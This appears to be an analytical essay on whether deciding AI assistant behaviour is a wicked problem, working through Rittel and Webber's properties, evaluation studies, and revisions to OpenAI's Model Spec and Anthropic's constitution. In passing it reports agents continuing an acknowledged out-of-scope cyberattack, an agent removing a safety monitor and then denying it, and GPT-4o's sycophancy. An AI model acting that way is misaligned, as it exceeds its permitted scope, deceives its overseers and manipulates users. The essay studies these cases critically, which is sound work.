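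The logical separation of facts and values is affected least. A criterion discovered late is still a value statement, just like one written down on the first day. CarCorp's staff mixed facts and values in practice, but Passi and Barocas could separate them afterwards by saying which formulation suits which priority. Rittel's argument also depends on telling the two apart. He wanted planners to make every step transparent so that other people could find the "ought" premises, which would be pointless if nobody could distinguish them from factual ones. Rudner rejected a separation of roles, but he too needed the logical separation, because he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make.

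"Lead quality" is a harder case. It sounds like something to measure, but CarCorp used it in a way that assumed only dealers' interests counted. A careful writer can replace it with two statements, one about how likely a dealer is to finance a person and one about whom CarCorp wants to serve. She may miss other such words, especially if she has never seen the problem framed differently.

Rittel and Webber thought that an analyst's world view is the strongest influence on how he explains a wicked problem. Wanting more officers, for example, may lead a police chief to believe that they reduce crime. That would explain why he holds the belief, but other people can still ask whether it is true, even if evidence about crime rarely settles the question completely.

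### Are ethical questions wicked too?

All three separations assume somebody can answer the ethical questions. Sweeting argues that many of these questions have the same structure as wicked problems. People describe a moral dilemma in different ways, and each description favours a different answer. Nobody can list all possible responses, and people can't settle the matter by experiment because each attempt affects somebody's life. Ethical theories give definite answers, but the theories conflict, and no higher authority decides which one to use.

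He thinks the two best-known types of ethical theory fail for the same reasons as the early design methods. Consequentialism judges actions by comparing their results with a goal, but a wicked problem provides no clear goal. Deontology judges actions by rules, and people who don't yet fully understand a situation may not know which rules apply. Someone who asks an ethicist for a fixed goal may therefore get an answer that is as open to revision as the design.

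A consequentialist could reply that an action can be right even if nobody can work out that it is. Sweeting responds that ethics has to concern actions people can take in situations as they find them. The consequentialist may be right philosophically, but an engineer can't build to a standard that nobody can apply. So Sweeting's argument counts against the hope that ethics will supply a complete target in advance.

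Ethics can still contribute something. Sweeting accepts that some ethical questions are tame, and that people often agree an act is wrong while disagreeing about why. CarCorp's staff didn't need to choose between moral theories to know that they must not invent people's credit scores. They could have treated such agreed prohibitions as fixed while they argued about the two formulations. Sweeting also suggests that ethics could learn from how designers revise a proposal and their view of the situation together. Revising a lending policy this way is less safe than revising a sketch, because people will have missed out on loans in the meantime.

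### Hard choices in AI development

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Rittel and Webber and apply similar ideas to AI. They distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under uncertainty, the right standard exists but the AI system doesn't know it yet. Systems that learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour are meant for this case. Under indeterminacy, the people concerned have not yet formed a standard or agreed on one, so more observation won't reveal it. This resembles the difference between Simon's architect, who retrieves missing requirements, and Schön's, who forms them as she works.

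Their idea of a hard choice comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may be in this position. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. An earlier version of the paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quotes Chang's view that a person can then create a reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, some values come into being only when someone chooses, and nobody could have specified them beforehand.

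Chang was writing mainly about individuals. An AI system affects many people, who may want to commit themselves to different options, and Dobbe and colleagues conclude that hard choices in AI are political. They don't want developers to make these choices on other people's behalf. They ask developers to look for them at four stages, which CarCorp's project can illustrate:

| Stage | What developers decide | A question for CarCorp |
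|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | What the system is for and whom it serves | Does it serve dealers, borrowers or both? |
| Featurization | What the system represents | Should it know why a person's credit is bad? |
| Optimization | What counts as good performance | Is it worse to hide a good borrower or to recommend a bad one? |
| Integration | How people can oversee it, object or leave | Can a borrower find out that it rejected her? |

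At each stage, developers are supposed to give the people affected a way to object and keep open the option of not building the system. Dobbe and colleagues quote advice from participatory design that designers should develop different visions and assess their consequences for the people affected, without trying to resolve political conflicts themselves. This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, except that the designer presents several formulations of the problem instead of a probability.

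Dobbe and colleagues give up most of the separation in time. They propose that developers resolve in advance only the questions that would otherwise prevent the system from working, and leave the rest for the people affected to judge in light of their own concerns. The proposal keeps much of the separation in roles, but it relies on developers, or whoever manages them, to decide which questions can wait and whom to consult. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that developers work under commercial pressure, and they call for democratic oversight with real power. Their paper presents a conceptual framework, which they call preliminary, and offers no evidence that companies would follow it or that borrowers would be treated more fairly if they did. CarCorp's paying customers were the dealers, so it would have needed some reason to consult the borrowers at all.

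## Is deciding how an AI assistant should behave a wicked problem?

At two in the morning, a father writes to an AI assistant that his three-year-old has a fever and a rash. The nearest hospital is a two-hour drive away, and the local clinic opens at eight. He asks whether he can wait until then. The assistant could tell him to leave now, ask more about the rash, explain the likely causes, or decline to give medical advice.

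The company that makes the assistant can't write this reply in advance, so it has to decide how the assistant should generally answer worried people who have a medical question and no doctor at hand. Rittel and Webber's ten properties offer a way to test whether this decision is a wicked problem. As Peters pointed out, nobody has clear rules for deciding whether a problem has a given property, so every verdict here is open to argument.

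### Writing down what a good answer is

Property 1 is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The company could ask doctors and parents to list what a good answer contains before they see one, but experiments suggest that reading some answers would change their lists. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people whose jobs involved language models as they evaluated a model's attempts to extract names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets.

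Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another, unsure how to treat names in hashtags, said "it's hard to know until you see it".

The company should treat these two kinds of drift differently. If a doctor reads an answer and adds "tell him to check whether the rash fades under a glass", she has probably noticed a real omission. If she stops requiring the assistant to always ask about other medicines because few answers did so, she may be lowering her standard to what the model can do.

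Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working on one task can't establish that, but it is notable that criteria drifted even in such a small, dull job.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) report evidence closer to the father's question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. In 2024 they asked five dietitians and five people who had received dietary advice to write criteria for answers about breakfast, Crohn's disease and weight loss. Ten other people did the same for mathematics teaching. Participants first wrote criteria from the request alone, then added to or refined them after reading answers from three models. The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian for some of the topics.

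| Topic of the criteria | Before reading answers | After reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Medical professionals | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0 | 4.2 |

The dietitians could state much of the medical content in advance, including limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits. They thought about clarity only when they read the answers. Reading also helped them notice dangers. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them.

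Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or whether people were fitting their criteria to the few answers they saw. Some new criteria just described those answers. After one answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether a food was ideal. The study can't settle the question, because no group spent the extra time thinking without seeing answers. Second thoughts alone might have produced some of the new criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see outputs and, if the budget allows, come back to look for omissions.

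### Discovering standards or forming them

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) studied whether people's standards change over time. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times. Participants scored each idea on overall quality and on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, giving 7,938 ratings in total.

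The repeated idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. Individual participants were inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.586 between their first and second ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The weight they gave to each criterion did not change significantly.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. When they subtracted each person's change of mind about the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gain was transient. But the shift they subtracted may itself be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the study doesn't show a gain. Its results look at least as much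 like noise as like drift. The stable weights don't show that the raters would have thought of no new criteria, because the form had no space for a ninth.

A much larger study, Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can prefer one answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The study used only pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, as far as network addresses can identify them, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes, so people were rejecting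 more answers without changing which model they preferred.

Chen and colleagues controlled for the language and difficulty of the questions. Their data did not include the questions themselves, so harder questions may still explain some of the rise. They also point out that voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

None of these studies shows whether people discover standards they already had, as Simon's account of design suggests, or form new ones, as Schön's suggests. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were pleasantly surprised that the criteria a model suggested matched what they wanted. This favours discovery, and a good checklist might have reminded them of many of those criteria in advance. But people can also mistake a plausible suggestion for something they wanted all along.

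Before release, the company can collect most of the standards that doctors and parents already hold. But if people form their standards from the answers they read, whoever picks the sample answers helps to set the standard. Parents might come to expect reassurance if they saw only calm replies, or demand warnings if the replies they saw began with warning signs. The company would then be testing its product against a standard that the product had helped to create. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the same effect on a larger scale, where AI systems may change the values by which people judge them.

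Property 1 therefore holds in part. The company can write down many of its criteria before people read real answers, but it should expect to revise them afterward.

### Deciding when the assistant is good enough

Property 2, the lack of a stopping rule, holds. The company can always test another symptom, another language or a more frightened parent. It could stop when the assistant misses no more emergencies than nurses on a telephone advice line do, but somebody has to choose that rule. A rule based on users' approval might not give a stable answer. In fourteen pairs of models that Chatbot Arena's users judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 per cent in 2023 to 23.3 per cent in 2024. With a limit of 20 per cent, these models would have passed in the first year and failed in the second without changing.

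Property 3, that solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, holds in part. Doctors can check whether a dose is right for a child's weight, and they can estimate how many children with this fever and rash are seriously ill. Suppose the figure is 1 in 500. If the assistant sends everyone to hospital, 499 families make a needless four-hour round trip for each child who needs treatment, and no medical fact determines whether that is too many.

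Property 4, the lack of a conclusive test, also holds in part. The company can invent cases with known diagnoses and count how often the assistant gives the right advice. It will have much more trouble learning what happened to the real child, or whether parents who get good answers at night gradually stop calling doctors. Großmann warns that people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards, and prefers to judge a system as negligence law judges people, by what they could have known at the time. Advice to wait could have been right by that standard even if the child later became seriously ill. The standard makes a single answer easier to assess, but somebody still has to decide how much care the assistant should take.

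### Taking a bad version back

Property 5, that every attempt is a one-shot operation, holds for the father, who makes one decision tonight. It mostly fails for the company, which can replace its model next week. OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o after an update had made it excessively agreeable. According to the forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, positive feedback from users had produced this behaviour, and many of them still rated the model highly. The company therefore can't rely on approval ratings to decide when to withdraw a version.

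The company can also release a new version to a few users first. Suppose that the new version causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 medical conversations, and that the company handles 10 million of these a day. A full release would harm about 100 people a day. A one-day trial with 1 per cent of the conversations would harm one person on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it would harm nobody, in which case the company would see nothing wrong. Even if the trial harmed someone, the company might never hear about it. Großmann makes the general point that very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

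Rolling back a model doesn't undo all of its effects. A rollback can't help a family that has already acted on bad advice. If parents stop using a night telephone line and the health service closes it, restoring the old model won't reopen the line. And if a company has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies.

### Options, causes and responsibility

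Property 6, that nobody can list all the solutions, holds. The father has only a few choices, such as calling an ambulance, driving now or waiting for the clinic, but the assistant has many more. It could ask for a photograph, ring the hospital or write again in an hour, and people will disagree about which of these it may do without asking him.

Property 7, that every problem is essentially unique, mostly does not apply here. Doctors routinely sort patients into types, and many types have a standard treatment. The dietitians' numerical limits make sense only because patients resemble one another. An overlooked difference can still be decisive, for example if the child takes a drug that weakens the immune system. The assistant therefore has good reason to ask questions first.

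Property 8 holds because the problem is a symptom of another. The father can't reach a doctor, perhaps because the region has too few, so he is asking a machine. A better assistant could make the shortage easier to ignore. *Position*, the 2026 paper on planet-centred AI, describes a similar effect in farming. Drones can reduce pesticide use where farmers fly them. But most smallholders can't get them, so the technology favours the large single-crop farms that depend on heavy pesticide use. The company can't supply the missing doctors, but it still has to decide what the assistant tells the father tonight.

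Property 9, that a problem has many explanations and the choice among them determines the remedy, holds in part. If the assistant wrongly reassures several parents, staff might blame gaps in its medical knowledge, training that rewarded it for pleasing people, or parents who left out details. Each explanation suggests a different repair. But the company can test such explanations by sending the same messages to two versions of its model that differ in only one respect, whereas a city can't repeat last year with fewer police officers to see what difference they made. These experiments are much harder when the suspected cause is outside the model, such as the lack of a clinic.

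Property 10, that the planner has no right to be wrong, applies once real families use the assistant. Before then, the company can make mistakes freely because the patients are invented.

| Property | Verdict | What the company can settle or test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Holds in part | Doses, known warning signs, agreed prohibitions |
| 2. No stopping rule | Holds | Whether the assistant meets a limit that somebody has chosen |
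| 3. Good or bad, not true or false | Holds in part | Whether the medical facts are right |
| 4. No conclusive test | Holds in part | Advice on invented cases with known diagnoses |
| 5. One-shot operation | Holds in part | Changes to the model that it can reverse |
| 6. No list of solutions | Holds | The few choices open to the father |
| 7. Essentially unique | Mostly fails | Methods for common types of case |
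| 8. Symptom of another problem | Holds | How well the assistant answers, given the shortage of doctors |
| 9. Explanation determines remedy | Holds in part | Causes inside the model |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Holds | Mistakes with invented patients |

Much of an assistant's other work is tamer. If a hospital asks it for a program that converts a child's weight into a dose, programmers can write tests with known answers that the program will either pass or fail. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study preferred ordinary code to a model's judgement for counting words, checking formats and finding particular phrases.

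However, even a simple test can hide a choice. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the model's output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which checked only for the symbol and so suited only one of them.

### Where other writers find the difficulty

People who have applied the idea of wickedness to AI disagree about what makes it difficult. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, mainly attribute the difficulty to values. They don't consider the technical limits of AI wicked, because these can be tested. Aligning AI systems with human goals is a better candidate. So is governing AI, because a technology that helps informed voters control their government is progress only for people who prefer democracy.

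Leech and colleagues nevertheless argue that suitably precise versions of all ten problems are not wicked. They expect a largely factual problem to have a near-optimal solution once people agree on a "loss function", a formula for scoring errors. But Rittel and Webber thought reaching such an agreement was the wicked part. In the father's case, people would have to agree on how many needless drives are as bad as one missed illness.

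*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes controlling a single AI system from steering a process in which AI systems do AI research and become increasingly capable. It calls only the second task wicked, because people can't fully define its requirements, each attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test a safeguard before using it. Those difficulties would remain even if everyone shared values. On this view, controlling the medical assistant is the first, easier kind of problem.

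Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to specifications only when they are closed, meaning that they no longer change in response to what the system does. The argument combines three claims: facts about what people choose don't show what they ought to choose, some values have no common scale, and AI systems change the world until the concepts in their specifications no longer fit it. For example, a developer might require an assistant to get users' consent before it acts. Users who have grown attached to the assistant might approve things they would otherwise have refused, and a specification that mentions only explicit approval wouldn't distinguish these approvals from any others.

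Spizzirri thinks that even hourly retraining would only replace one closed specification with another. That view seems too strict for the medical assistant. Spizzirri accepts that regular updates can keep the gap tolerable, and that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. If the assistant continually revised its own standards, they could also drift towards whatever it already does, as the bus shelter program's requirements did, but parents need it to take the same warning signs seriously every night.

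Großmann argues more broadly that alignment is not well defined, can't be solved in general, and would not be enough to make society safe. The second claim relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can verify how every sufficiently complex system will behave. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that developers can meet narrow objectives under restricted conditions. The proofs show only that verification is hard, not that it is wicked. The third claim is more relevant to the father, because if every assistant sends every feverish child to the same hospital, the emergency department may be overwhelmed even if each reply is reasonable.

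*Position* applies the concept to planetary problems people use AI to tackle, such as protecting biodiversity, not to how assistants behave. It separates problems where values conflict from problems where knowledge is missing, and reserves its most demanding methods for problems with both difficulties. The father's question mainly involves a conflict of values, because doctors know a lot about fevers. *Position* recommends comparing options for such problems on several measures, such as missed illnesses and needless drives. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also rejects a purely technical account, but denies that the task is to find the "correct" values. LaCroix instead defines the problem by the relationship between principals and the agents who act for them.

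### The case that alignment is mostly technical

Someone who considers alignment mostly technical can reply that many failures involve no dispute about how the assistant should behave. Nobody wants it to invent a dose or to tell a father whatever he hopes to hear. Großmann, although a critic of alignment, cites an example from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AI agents continued a cyberattack even though they had recognised that nobody intended it. One described the attack as "outside intended scope", then argued for continuing because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. A clearer statement of the goal would probably not have stopped an agent that already knew the attack was unintended. Engineers can measure how often agents behave this way, and test remedies, without first settling any moral controversy.

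*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to marriage and international relations, which people have to maintain and can't solve once and for all. One reader replied that a system generally competent at such maintenance would itself be a solution. That is a fair point about the word "solve", but people would still have to agree on what competent maintenance looks like. The same reader also called the problem as a whole wicked.

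The technical view is right about much of the work on the medical assistant. Engineers can train it to ask about the rash before giving advice, and measure how reliably it does so, whatever the company decides about caution. They might find that one version sends 40 per cent fewer families on needless drives than another but misses one more seriously ill child in every 100,000. Their tests can establish both figures, but the company still has to decide which version to release.

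## Do written specifications for AI models evolve with the models?

Once a company has decided how cautious its medical assistant should be, it needs to write the decision down so that the people who train, test and use the model know what to expect. A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave, whatever the developer calls it. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both companies have rewritten these documents as their models improved, but rewriting alone doesn't show that the standard and the models co-evolve. For that, three things have to be true of a revision:

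- The standard itself changes.
- Somebody changes it because of what models did, or what people did with them.
- The new standard alters later models.

Withdrawing a model because it fails an unchanged standard is ordinary correction rather than co-evolution. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini that was meant to change the length of its answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company withdrew it within a week, after automated monitoring flagged more of its content. The standard that the model failed did not change.

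### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is better known but harder to classify. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, several such signals score the responses the model writes, and high-scoring responses become more likely.

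The weight of such a signal can determine which reply scores higher. Suppose a man tells the model that he is leaving his job to sell a doubtful product. The main reward signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight, the honest reply scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.54. If it has half, the honest reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering reply scores higher whenever the thumbs signal has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good.

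OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, with a note describing the model as more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, it blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal.

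OpenAI's usual tests had missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on them, and the small group of users who tried it before the launch liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The written rule did not need to change, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"…* had covered that aim when OpenAI revised the Spec two months earlier. By the Spec's wording, then, this was an ordinary correction. OpenAI instead changed its rules for launching a model. It committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when users liked the model.

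Those launch rules are part of the standard in practice, because they determine which models people get. OpenAI changed them because of what GPT-4o did, and in March 2026 it still listed sycophancy among the things it tests for. On this wider reading, the episode is a case of co-evolution. But it is a poor example of a requirement that nobody could have stated beforehand, since staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had the right criterion but gave it too little weight against users' approval. Similarly, the council choosing a freeway route knew that displaced families mattered before it knew how much.

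### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. The table gives the main revisions since then, with the reasons the company gave.

| Date | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A much longer text, with less caution on sensitive topics | People should be free to explore and debate ideas |
| 12 September 2025 | Agents must keep to an agreed scope and limit side effects | Models were moving beyond chat |
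| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, and a section discouraging emotional reliance on the model | Supporting people's well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries |
| 18 August 2026 | A section on being clear about capabilities and limits; some guidance for older models removed | Clarity, and some guidance was out of date |
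| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; most style rules retired | More capable models need judgement where instructions run out |

The February 2025 revision mostly reflects a view about intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents this view as a principle, which a company could adopt without learning anything new from its models.

OpenAI introduced its rules for agents with a new product. When a model only answers questions, people have little reason to ask how much of a user's money it may spend or which files it may delete. OpenAI compared an agent to a consultant who works within an agreed scope. New abilities prompted this change more than any particular behaviour did, and OpenAI could have foreseen much of it because people already had long experience of hiring consultants.

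The revision of 27 October 2025 is the most convincing case in the text itself. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year before and had not treated as a priority. By October it had added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, with examples about loneliness and emotional closeness. This goes beyond the older rule against flattery, since a model can be frank with a lonely person and still become the only one they talk to. People confided in ChatGPT partly because it had become good to talk to, so the product had helped to create the problem that the new section addresses.

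A follower of Simon would object that people had already confided in ELIZA, a very simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, to his dismay. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the concern, though its importance would have been hard to judge before millions of people were having such conversations.

A model can also change before its specification does. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI retrained its GPT-5 Instant model to recognise distress, more than three weeks before it published the new guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that much of the writing is translating existing work on behaviour and safety into simpler terms. The public text may therefore record a new standard that staff have already adopted and trained into a model. Anyone who infers cause and effect from the revision dates will sometimes get them the wrong way round.

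### The reorganisation of October 2026

The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec organises the guidance under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies this on the grounds that its models are becoming more capable, taking more consequential actions and facing situations that their instructions don't cover.

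The revision followed reports of misbehaving agents, but neither reporter cited here says that the incidents led to it. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported on such agents six weeks before the revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions another incident, which OpenAI had disclosed only the week before, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The new text has a section telling the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, but a week is very little time to reorganise a document that dozens of people help to write. An agent that disables a monitor and lies about it has also broken the older rules on honesty, so training it not to do so again would be ordinary correction.

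The changes may also be smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The order of authority among instructions is basically the same, as are the "red-line principles", the commitments on human safety and human rights that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained.

One addition to the Spec could make later changes harder to follow. The model should consider what a person would want on reflection, without treating its own prediction as that person's decision, and OpenAI applies the same approach to the Spec's instructions. When the text doesn't fit a new case, the model can now sometimes handle it without waiting for a revision. This is sensible, because no committee can keep up with every conversation. But the change log records only changes to the text, so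 it would not show a shift in how models interpret an unchanged sentence.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's first public constitution, from May 2023, was a list of principles, some of which it adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In training, a model used the principles to criticise and revise its own responses and to choose the better of two responses. Anthropic said that models had sometimes become judgmental or annoying during development, so it added principles to encourage more proportionate responses. It also described writing a principle against unwelcome behaviour as a general method.

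This small example meets all three conditions more clearly than most of OpenAI's revisions do. People had asked for an ethical model, got one that preached, and discovered that they also cared about not being lectured. They then changed the list, which went directly into training. Nobody outside the company can tell how many principles came about this way.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay that explains its reasons and relies more on judgement than on rules. The company thought that a model trained on a narrow rule might learn something unwanted about itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic therefore chose the form of the new text partly because of how it expected training to work.

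OpenAI has also moved from detailed rules towards values. But Mowshowitz still contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the contrast has, if anything, grown.

### Does a new text change the model?

If revising a specification doesn't change how the models behave, only the document has evolved. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as written mainly for people, so someone has to turn each revision into training. When OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company is exploring new ways to teach the values and will share the results later.

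The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. This is encouraging for anyone who revises a specification, because training in giving advice carried over to the quite different task of facing a dilemma oneself.

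Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because some kinds of training on principles carry over to new situations and many don't. A developer can't tell which kind it has by reading the written principles. For example, a revised paragraph on loneliness might change how a model answers someone who mentions being lonely, but not how it answers someone who asks for company every evening without using the word.

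Examples in a specification can have a related weakness. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they don't show what to do when the principles conflict. A model could get all of these examples right without learning how OpenAI wants it to weigh honesty against care.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how closely the company's models followed the Spec in 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the text. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. With this many conversations, chance can't explain the gap between 72 and 89, but it could easily explain the one between 89 and 87. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded all the responses, including its own. The researchers had checked the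 marking guides against human judgements, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it.

### Has any revision merely lowered the standard?

Those figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to the models, because Guo and Wolfe judged every model by a recent text. They point out that some increase was to be expected, since the Spec had changed after the older models were trained. To separate the two effects, they would have to test old and new models against old and new texts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the results were these:

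| | Compliance with the old text | Compliance with the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 72% |
| New model | 81% | 88% |

The new model scores 16 points higher than the old one when judged by the new text, but only one point higher by the old text. The models have changed to fit the new standard, and whether that is progress depends on whether the new text is an improvement. The new text is not an easier test, because the old model does worse on it than on the old text. If the old model's compliance had risen from 80 to 90 per cent under the new text with no retraining, that would suggest a lowered standard, as with the bus shelter whose score rose when the program changed the weights.

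OpenAI's procedure allows its Model Spec to change along with its models. The company says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. It also aims to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of its current models. A target that close is useful to engineers, but the document will tend to leave out ambitions that would take years to meet, so a high compliance rate is less impressive than it looks.

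The known change that looks most like a lowered standard concerns side effects. In October 2026, soon after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the top level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also added a stricter rule at the top level, which requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. If agents had often been failing the old rule, its demotion would look like lowering the standard to match their behavior. The published tests don't yet cover agents, so they can't show whether this happened.

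The other candidates are weaker. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat passages about loving humanity and being curious as matters of style and cut them back. The change may have made the standard worse, but he doesn't suggest that the models had failed to meet the old one. The guidance removed in August 2026 was for models that could not reason before answering. OpenAI's paper on its approach gives an example of advice that had become unnecessary. Earlier models had to be told to show their working on hard calculations, but newer ones learn to do so in training. Dropping an instruction that a model no longer needs doesn't lower the standard for its answers.

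There is no clear case of a revision that only lowered the standard to suit the models. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company that made such a revision would have little reason to put it in a change log.

### Small steps and the wrong level

OpenAI releases models and revises them in use, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It argues that some situations arise only when very many people use a model. The October 2025 guidance supports this argument, but the GPT-4o episode supports it less well. The fault did become obvious within days of release, and the company could reverse it. But testers had noticed something before the launch, and the trial with a small group of users, itself a small, cautious step, had produced misleading results.

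Rittel and Webber had another reason to distrust small steps. Under their eighth property, they argued that success at too low a level of a problem can make the higher levels harder to change. After April 2025, the obvious small step was to test for flattery. A higher-level question was whether users' approval should help train a model that people consult about their lives, and a still higher one was whether a company should offer such a companion to everybody. A developer could get very good at reducing flattery without ever addressing either question.

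OpenAI did move up a level to some extent. The section on real-world ties concerns people's dependence on the model, not just the tone of its replies, and the company has also committed not to optimise responses for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit users. By then, however, many people had grown attached to its models, which made withdrawing one much harder than rewriting a section on emotional reliance. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and it brought the model back for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

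People learned a good deal about dependence by watching it develop, so this is not an argument for waiting until somebody has found the right level. But it does suggest that developers should look beyond the evidence they get most easily from iterative deployment. Thumbs ratings and trials of new versions come from people who still use the product. They can show which of two versions those people prefer, but they leave out people who stopped because they were relying on it too much, and the friends those people used to call instead.

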